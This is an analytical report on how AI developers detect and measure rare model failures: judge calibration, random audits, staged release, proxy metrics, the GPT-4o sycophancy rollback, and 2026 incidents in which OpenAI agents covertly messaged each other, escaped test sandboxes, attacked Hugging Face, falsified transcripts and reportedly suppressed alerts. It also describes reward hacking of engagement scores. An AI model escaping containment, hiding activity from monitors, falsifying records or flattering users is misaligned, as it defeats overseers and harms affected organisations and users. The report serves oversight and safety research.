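Counting every score of 7 or more as a serious failure would give two failures using GPT-5.5's scores, none using either Claude model's, and one using the reference scores. Opus 4.8 still ranked sessions by severity better than any other single judge, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. It would be good for finding the 50 worst sessions, but to estimate prevalence, a developer would first need to recalibrate its scores against human labels.

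Running the same judge again did little to correct its bias. Averaging judges from different companies worked better, because one may be too severe where another is too lenient. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, especially Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The most accurate single judge was off by 0.90 points on average. The best group of three was off by 0.82, but Apollo Research chose that group using the same data it used to measure the error.

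The reference scores also came from language models, which had information about the inserted failure. Apollo's staff agreed with these scores in 99 of the 100 sessions they checked by hand, but a judge could still do well by sharing the reference models' biases. Only 45 sessions had the highest severity, so the results provide little evidence about catastrophic failures. Because the researchers chose which failures to insert, the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate for ordinary sessions, which a developer would need to correct a prevalence estimate.

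Cost limits how widely developers can use the better judges. Apollo paid about $0.04 to grade a session with the cheap model it recommends and $0.42 with Opus 4.8. Grading 10 million such sessions would cost about $400,000 with the cheap model or $4.2 million with Opus 4.8, so developers screen or sample first. OpenAI has reported that the model's written reasoning became less readable with GPT-6 Astra, which could further reduce the sensitivity of judges that rely on it.

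### Outcomes that a block hides

Even a perfect judge can't overcome selective feedback. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests a day for help with a chemical process and allows 4,000 others, none of which leads to any known harm. This is little evidence about the blocked requests, which the filter chose because they looked worse. Model refusals hide outcomes in the same way, as do monitors that stop an agent from running a command.

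Selective feedback also affects prevalence estimates. Pinterest counts only content that at least one user saw that day, which is right for measuring exposure but omits content the company removed before anyone saw it. A stricter chatbot filter could halve the rate of harmful replies that reach users even if the model still wrote as many as before. If an attacker then found a way round the filter, the old rate would return. Developers should therefore record what the model writes before filtering as well as what users receive.

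Reviewing only a monitor's alarms can make it look better than it is. Suppose a monitor raises 10,090 alarms, of which 90 are real cases, and misses ten others. Reviewers who read only the alarms will know of just the 90, so the monitor will appear to have caught everything. They may learn of the other ten only through a complaint or an incident. Training the monitor on the confirmed cases would only give it more examples of what it already detects.

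### Random audits and staged release

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not. Auditing 2,000 a day can expose a common fault in the monitor within a day. Rare behaviour takes much longer to measure, since a year of such audits without finding a case would only show that the rate is probably below one in 240,000. The sample also omits people whose conversations the developer is not allowed to keep or read. Privacy can restrict audits further. In the disempowerment study, for example, nobody at Anthropic read the raw conversations in the main sample, and the human check used conversations on which users had given feedback.

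A developer can learn about blocked cases by letting a small random share through and weighting the results. If it allows one in 100, each outcome counts as 100. This is acceptable only when the possible harm is minor. For dangerous requests, the developer can let the model write the reply and then withhold it from the user. A judge can label the reply within minutes, so the developer learns what the model would have written, but not what the user would have done with it. For agents, the developer can similarly run the blocked command in a copy of the system.

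Staged release limits the damage while the developer gathers evidence. The developer gives a new model to a small share of users, watches for failures and widens access if the results are good. Suppose the new model handles 1% of ChatGPT's traffic, or about 25 million messages a day, and fails once in 10 million replies. It will fail about 2.5 times a day, compared with 250 times after a full release. The chance of at least one failure on the first day is 92%, but reviewers using the monitor in the earlier example would have to find it among about 25,000 false alarms.

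If the developer randomly assigns users to the old and new models, it can also compare the two in the same week, so changes in what people ask affect both equally. Even with a perfect judge, it needs enough replies to expect about 23 failures from the old model if it is to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one fails twice as often. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies, collecting that many from 1% of traffic takes a little over two hours. For one that occurs once in 10 million, it takes about nine days.

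Those figures apply only if the first users resemble the rest. Developers often start with employees, paying customers or invited organisations, who may use the model more competently and in fewer languages than the public. Attackers may not get access until later, or may wait for the full release before using a method they have found. A short first stage also ends before slow harms appear, such as a user becoming dependent on the model over several months.

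## Early signals used in place of outcomes

Some harms take months to appear, and others are too rare for a trial release or a random audit to catch. Developers then use a proxy, a quicker or more frequent signal that stands in for the outcome, such as complaints, ratings or minor rule violations. A proxy can cut the feedback delay from months to hours, but it can also mislead developers, because a change to the system can improve the proxy while making the outcome worse.

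### What makes a proxy valid

Medical researchers call their proxies surrogate endpoints. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as an example of one that works. Lowering high blood pressure brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. A company testing a new blood pressure drug therefore only has to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

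Irregular heartbeats looked like an equally promising early signal, because people who had many premature beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress those beats. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes a trial, CAST, that tested whether suppressing them would prevent sudden deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The trial ended early, after an average follow-up of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of dying.

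In a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, patients on the drug did better on the proxy but worse on the outcome. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 8% of the lorcainide patients examined had severe irregular beats, compared with 38% on placebo. By then, nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. The heartbeat figures were also subject to selective feedback, because they covered only the 58 patients who were still alive and available.

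In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard that would rule out such cases. *Informed decision‐making* explains that a valid test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If a doctor already knows a patient's surrogate readings, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not change the doctor's estimate of the patient's risk. The heart drugs failed because they raised the risk of death in ways that the count of premature beats did not reflect.

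For a language model, the "treatment" is an update. Suppose a developer uses complaints as a proxy for invented facts. The old version invents a fact in 1% of replies, and users complain about 10% of those, or 1 reply in 1,000. The new version invents facts in 2% of replies but writes more convincingly, so users complain about only 3% of those, or 0.6 replies in 1,000. Complaints have fallen by 40% while invented facts have doubled. In both versions, a reply that draws a complaint may still be far more likely than average to contain an invented fact, but that correlation doesn't help the developer choose between the versions.

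Few proxies could meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers it important in concept but of limited use in practice. A developer can still check whether the proxy and the outcome changed together over several past updates, and consider what could change one without the other. Evidence from one setting may not apply in another, so a developer needs to recheck a proxy that works for chat before relying on it for agents.

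### Worsening sentiment

Users often react when a model disappoints them, even if they don't know what went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions. Language models search stored ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused the change. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

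A twofold increase does little to help reviewers find a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations overall, and the twofold figure applies to it, it occurs in about 2 in 100,000 conversations with worsening sentiment. A reviewer would have to read about 35,000 of these for an even chance of finding one case, compared with 69,000 conversations chosen at random. By contrast, in the previous section's example, a conversation flagged by the monitor was about 900 times as likely as an average one to contain the behaviour.

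A developer who reads only the conversations in which the user's mood worsens would also miss most cases. If these are 10% of conversations, and the behaviour is twice as common in them as in the rest, they contain only about 18% of cases. The developer can't correct for this without knowing how often the behaviour upsets users, which may change with every update.

The twofold figure is also an average over many kinds of violation, and Sheahan doesn't give the sample size or the underlying rates. Much of it may come from common, irritating faults, such as one she describes in which a model ended eight replies in a row with the same needless question. A user who believes a convincing lie may not get upset, so for some serious failures the signal could work less well than random sampling. Language models also labelled which conversations contained violations, and they may be more likely to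 label the same behaviour a violation when the user is upset.

Sentiment is more useful for discovering failures, because the user's reaction may explain what happened. In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether it should remove single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows and made no backup. The user then reported that it had deleted all their data, and Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect otherwise. The search also found a possible romance scam, partly by luck, because the user wanted help rewriting messages that asked another person for money, and those messages described the user's own distress.

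The search also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, though no one had specified them in advance. This is good evidence that it detects real faults, at least common ones.

### Ratings, A/B tests and the GPT-4o update

Developers get far more feedback from ratings and A/B tests than from complaints. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users try a new version while others keep the old one. In April 2025, ratings and A/B tests led OpenAI to release a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

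Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing employees, that these users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Ratings, preferences and return visits all depend on whether people enjoy the replies, so they are not independent confirmation, though they can look like it.

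The warnings came from people who had used the model at length. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though OpenAI says that these tests did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened an internal discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test that could have shown whether the model was sycophantic. It launched the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

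OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. After two days of monitoring, it concluded on Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

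OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the flattery. Hogarth and colleagues would call this a wicked learning environment, even though the feedback was fast and plentiful.

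The rollback also dealt with only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis. They came to light over months, while the ratings arrived within days, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

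Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testers more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published with the model that August, reported that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the drop may partly reflect the model learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic. A random sample of replies from early A/B tests is better evidence, because it came from real use. In that sample, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying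 users.

### Small failures as predictors of large ones

Other proxies are milder or earlier versions of the outcome. An agent might break a minor rule, take one step towards something harmful, or have a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not). These events happen often enough to count within days. If they have the same causes as the serious failures, reducing them should also reduce the serious failures.

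Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, gave this argument its best-known form in 1931. He claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent a proportionate number of large ones. Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and that minor and major accidents often have different causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were well protected against such disasters, even though measures that prevent falls and cuts do little to prevent explosions.

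The ratio of minor to serious accidents may change with the system, even among accidents of the same kind, which Heinrich's defenders can say he was writing about. Waymo's crash figures allow a rough test. At human rates, there would be about 18 injury crashes for every one that caused a serious injury or a death. Applied to the injury crashes that Waymo's cars had, this ratio predicts about ten serious ones. They had about three, and if ten were the true average, three or fewer would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The injury crashes correctly indicated an improvement but understated its size. A different system could have fewer small failures but a larger share of serious ones.

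Nuclear engineers estimate how close each event came to disaster instead of relying on a fixed ratio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run its accident sequence precursor analysis programme since 1979. Analysts take a real event, such as the loss of a pump, and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the reactor core overheat. An event with a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to overheating counts for far more than an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

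A developer could do the same for agents. Suppose that agents try to delete data outside their assigned task 2,000 times a month. A permission check lets through one attempt in 1,000, and the backups fail one time in 50. The expected number of permanent losses is

2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 0.04 a month,

or about one every two years. But if an agent that gets past the permission check can usually delete the backups too, the expected number is close to two a month, about 50 times higher. Nuclear analysts have decades of data on how equipment fails, alone and together. AI developers have much less, so their estimates of the remaining safeguards could easily be wrong by more than their counts of the attempts.

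Precursors are most informative when the later accident follows the same path. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the fault in time. Eighteen months later, the same sequence at Three Mile Island, with the reactor at nearly full power, melted part of the core. The first event had revealed the mechanism, but no one could have predicted from a count of such events when the second would occur.

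Road safety researchers use time-to-collision as a continuous measure of how close two road users come to a collision. It is the time they have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has two seconds. Researchers can record the shortest time in each encounter and extrapolate to zero, which means a collision, using extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues applied to prompts.

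There is fairly good evidence that such conflicts predict crashes. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which fitted about 100 cars in the Washington area with cameras and sensors for a year, recorded more than 700 near-crashes and fewer than 100 crashes. Guo and colleagues concluded in 2010 that drivers with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes, but that using near-crashes tended to underestimate the effect of risk factors such as inattention. Time-to-collision may also imply a different risk depending on who is driving, in which case it would fail Prentice's standard. A computer that brakes faster than a person can safely leave a shorter gap, so comparing the two on this measure could make the computer look more dangerous than it is.

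These three cases suggest that a developer should prefer early signals that lie on a specific path to the serious outcome. A rude reply and an attempt to run a forbidden delete command both break rules, but only the attempt is a plausible precursor to data loss. When the agent in AISI's July test tried to put malicious code into a public project, one maintainer's refusal stopped it, which makes the attempt much more informative than a hundred breaches of formatting rules. People can also misread a near miss like this as a sign that the system is safe.

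### How training wears out a proxy

A proxy that works while developers only observe it may stop working once they train a model on it. Suppose each reply's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores two points above average is then typically only one point better. Choosing high-scoring replies still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the score. Training can do worse, because it also rewards new kinds of reply that raise the score without improving quality, for example by adding flattery.

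*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The versions were trained partly with a reward model that predicts which of two replies people will find more engaging. Before each release, Meta measured the new version's "win rate", which is how often the reward model ranked its replies above the old version's. Meta then ran week-long A/B tests to see how many people used the chatbot and how much.

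| | Version 11 | Version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on real users' conversations | typically 50–65% for successful versions | 70.7% |
| Change in share of people using it | +4.47% | +0.05% |
| Change in use per active user | +18.2% | −2.9% |

Version 12 had an unusually high win rate, yet its users did not engage more than before. Its win rate was only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers, so there was conflicting evidence before the A/B test result was known. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. Engagement recovered in the next three versions. The case clearly shows that a score can improve while the outcome gets worse, but one failure is weak evidence for setting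 the limit at exactly 65%.

Engagement is itself a proxy for whether a chatbot is good for people, and GPT-4o's sycophantic update would probably have done well on it. Yu and colleagues describe a similar "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure in safety benchmarks, where a test scenario stands in for harm and a numerical score stands in for the scenario. Each added step gives the score another way to improve without reducing harm.

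Proxies also go out of date as conversations and models change. A Meta reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with human annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch, but on only 57.2% from the October batch, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining with the October data raised agreement to 72.1%.

More ratings won't remove a bias that the raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training on human preferences, assuming the reward model has unlimited data, and traces sycophancy to the preferences. An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when those users' traits were visible, and its own experiments produced similar targeting. If 2% of users are susceptible and enjoy the harmful replies, the average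 rating will go up.

One defence is to track several signals over different periods. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts a range of user behaviours instead of a single positive reaction, which makes it easier to notice when a model is exploiting one of them. Another is to avoid using at least one measure to train the model or choose between versions, so that the developer can check the others against it.

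### Records that let a developer check a proxy

A developer can test a proxy against the outcome only if it has kept the right records. The SPIRIT-Surrogate checklist calls for medical researchers to address surrogate outcomes in the trial protocol, before they have results. A developer could similarly write an entry about its proxy before each release. The table uses forbidden delete commands as a proxy for permanent data loss.

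| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The outcome and its unit | Permanent losses of user data per million agent tasks |
| The proxy and the forecast | Forbidden delete commands will fall by half, and so will losses |
| The reason to expect both to move together | Most past losses began with such a command |
| What could separate them | The agent deletes data through a script that the monitor can't read |
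| Exact versions | The model, its instructions, the judge and the judge's instructions |
| The population | All agent tasks except those of business customers |
| Any use of the proxy in training | None, or the date when training on it began |
| How and when to look for the outcome | Check backups and support requests after 90 days |
| Cases that the proxy did not flag | A random sample of 2,000 tasks with no forbidden command |

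Without the random sample, the developer would look for losses only in cases the proxy had already flagged. Changing the judge can also shift the proxy, so Yu and colleagues recommend recording the judge's version and the exact wording of its scoring rules.

After several releases, the developer can check how often the proxy and the outcome moved in the same direction. Agreement in eight of ten updates is modest evidence for the proxy, since coin tosses would match at least that often about 5% of the time. Updates made after training on the proxy began need a separate count, because earlier agreement is weak evidence that the proxy still tracks the outcome. If permanent losses are too rare to show any change, the developer can use losses that users recovered from instead, and record the assumption that recoverable and permanent losses change together.

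## What incident reports show, and how late they arrive

Developers learn of some serious failures only after they happen, because no test, monitor or early signal caught them. The best-documented example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A team at OpenAI had noticed related behaviour almost two months earlier, but the company realised its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had stopped and announced the attack.

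### How OpenAI learned of the attack

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May. An agent that needed a missing file left a note in an internal service that supplies software to agents, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into an unintended message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, which was supposed to be impossible.

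In late June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, with its usual cyber-misuse filters switched off. The table lists what people noticed before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening.

| Date | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Training continued |
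| 27 June | On-call staff got a security alert and traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | They advised that the test could go on |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service | They rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It cut off the attackers and announced the attack on 16 July |
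| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff got an alert about unusual account activity | They investigated and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and access keys it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

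OpenAI gives several reasons why nobody connected the signals sooner. On-call staff had come across the message board in June, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or understand its significance. The behaviour also did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it needed expertise from several teams. OpenAI already had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had mainly used it on coding agents inside the company, not on agents in training and tests.

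The repairs in July also left agents with a reason to look for another way out of the test, because they still had tasks they could not solve. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Responders had closed one route out, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

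The feedback delay depends on which behaviour we count from. OpenAI recognised its role nine days after the attack began, but 23 days after the June alert and 55 days after a team first saw the messages. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

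OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning much more widely. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods after learning what to look for, and it does not give a false-positive rate. Under its new rules, staff should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If false alarms are frequent, staff might dismiss alerts too readily.

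### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack before it had finished its own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, which studies ways to control untrustworthy AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

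The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators' evidence improved between visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show how agents attacked, but left out agents that used the message board for other purposes. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from agents that had interacted with the board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

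METR also reached a different view of the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking online for solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. But they believed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the reason for the attack.

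Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had tampered with it. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The cases METR found were small and obvious trials, but it can't rule out having missed subtler ones. METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack to see whether the behaviour would recur.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. One copy left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and others tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign of deliberate deception, but is not confident that it would have noticed any. Undetected deception is a greater concern than usual here because the same model had taken part in the attack. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanations of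 why particular agents acted as they did, which depended more on the model's interpretation.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that, apart from what the report notes, it removed nothing important to the conclusions.

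Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, points out that these dates leave out the activity OpenAI noticed in May. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told the site that the researchers had done a good job but said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. The investigators also depend on companies' goodwill for access to future incidents. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

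A few weeks earlier, METR had called for much broader access in such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing a narrower investigation first. The six-day investigation served that purpose reasonably well for the attack itself, but its scope did not include why nobody acted on the earlier signals, which is the question most relevant to prevention.

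### Other incidents and their delays

Other cases came to light after the attack on Hugging Face, and many had happened before it.

| Incident (all dates 2026) | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI's agents exchange forbidden messages | From 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August |
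| OpenAI's agents take over a German website | May | By September | September |
| OpenAI's agents reach non-public Australian government data | June | By September | September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| A fourth incident at Anthropic | January | August | September |

OpenAI took nine days to recognise its role in the Hugging Face attack, a short time compared with the other cases. The victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion, investigated it and published its findings, so OpenAI could compare them with its own records. The owner of a small website may never notice a few strange edits, or may assume they are spam.

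Outsiders also uncovered some of the later cases. Reuters journalists linked OpenAI's agents to the German website, and then to ten more sites where agents had left messages for one another. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Reuters drew on the work of six independent investigators and the ten sites included a teacher's chemistry pages.

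Anthropic's fourth incident shows how a search of stored records can miss cases. The company used AI agents to scan 141,000 transcripts and found three breaches. The scan missed the fourth incident, which was in another set of transcripts where a model had internet access. Staff found these transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR. The scan could also have missed incidents that nobody has found.

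Meta and Google have acknowledged incidents too. Both companies blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm made the mistake, and the model changed another company's internal systems. Meta confirmed this in August, after the news site The Information reported it.

These disclosures came soon after the public broadcaster KQED warned, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that developers who had reported no containment failures might still have had some. At the time, in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any.

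### Why incident counts are not rates

METR had collected examples of misbehaving agents before the attack. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers February and March and documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents include escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what an agent had done. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information.

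This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond one company. But such a collection reflects how hard each company looked and what it was willing to share, as well as how its agents behaved. A company that monitors its agents closely may report more incidents than one that has less safe agents but monitors them less closely.

Later figures are much higher, but they count different things. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. California's lawsuit mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI reported these itself and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands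 of security incidents. One attack can affect several organisations and involve hundreds of agents, so these figures can't be added together or used to show a trend.

For estimating a rate, the attack in OpenAI's July tests is closer to one event than to 700, because most of the 700 attackers joined after reading messages from the others. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of them, but that share is not the chance that an agent will attack another company.

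The number of incidents that people report depends on three probabilities as well as on the number that occur:

reported incidents = actual incidents × chance that someone notices × chance that they recognise an AI agent as the cause × chance that they report it

If each of these probabilities is one in two, 44 reported incidents represent about 350 actual ones, and if each is one in ten, they represent 44,000. Without separate estimates of these probabilities, 44 is only a lower bound. The first probability can also fall as agents become more capable. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company reported in October that agents inside it could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

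A growing count of incidents may only mean that people are looking harder. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the attack prompted OpenAI to review about 50 petabytes of data, which the company expects to take months. The total will probably keep rising during the review even if OpenAI's agents have stopped misbehaving. To see whether incidents are becoming more common, analysts need to count them by the date they happened rather than the date they were discovered.

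Counting incidents by date makes the most recent months look too safe. Suppose half of all incidents come to light within three months. At any given time, people will know of fewer than half of those from the past three months. Epidemiologists correct for similar delays by dividing recent case counts by the share of cases they expect to know about so far. AI developers could do the same, but they have few recorded delays from which to estimate that share. Those delays also come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests.

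To turn a count into a rate, analysts also need a denominator, such as the number of agent tasks in which a similar incident could have happened. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 transcripts amount to about two per 100,000 transcripts. But a model could have breached an outside organisation only in tests with internet access, so the rate in those tests was probably much higher. Neither rate applies to ordinary users, because they give agents different tasks.

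Analysts can't estimate a rate precisely from a single event, even when they know the denominator and have missed nothing. If one serious incident happens in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from about one every 40 years to more than five a year.

### Learning from a single case

Developers can still learn a lot from one incident. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how organisations learn from events that are too rare for statistics. They suggest studying each event in much more detail, with several observers and competing explanations. They also suggest learning from near misses and from hypothetical events that could have happened in slightly different circumstances.

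In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went back to stored records and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs behind the research model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. OpenAI already had evidence of both trends, but nobody had looked for them.

OpenAI also tested how often models attack surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym, varying the models' instructions and the software around them. In preliminary results, the rate fell more than 100-fold when a model had the standing instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that customers face a much lower risk than the attack alone might imply. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself, after the incident, and used only ExploitGym tasks.

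March and colleagues warn that a near miss can support opposite conclusions. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, one observer may conclude that the airspace is dangerous and another that the safeguards work. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, was ambiguous in the same way. Agents had seized control of an internal service, which showed that they could defeat a security barrier, but responders had found and removed them, which could suggest that the company had the problem under control.

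March and colleagues add that people can agree on an explanation that is wrong. An independent account can help, as the disagreement between OpenAI and METR about motive shows. It would help more if the investigators did not rely on the developer for nearly all their data.

### What developers must report

Laws on AI incidents differ mainly in which events developers have to report and how quickly.

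| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act | The same incidents, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most others |
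| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours |

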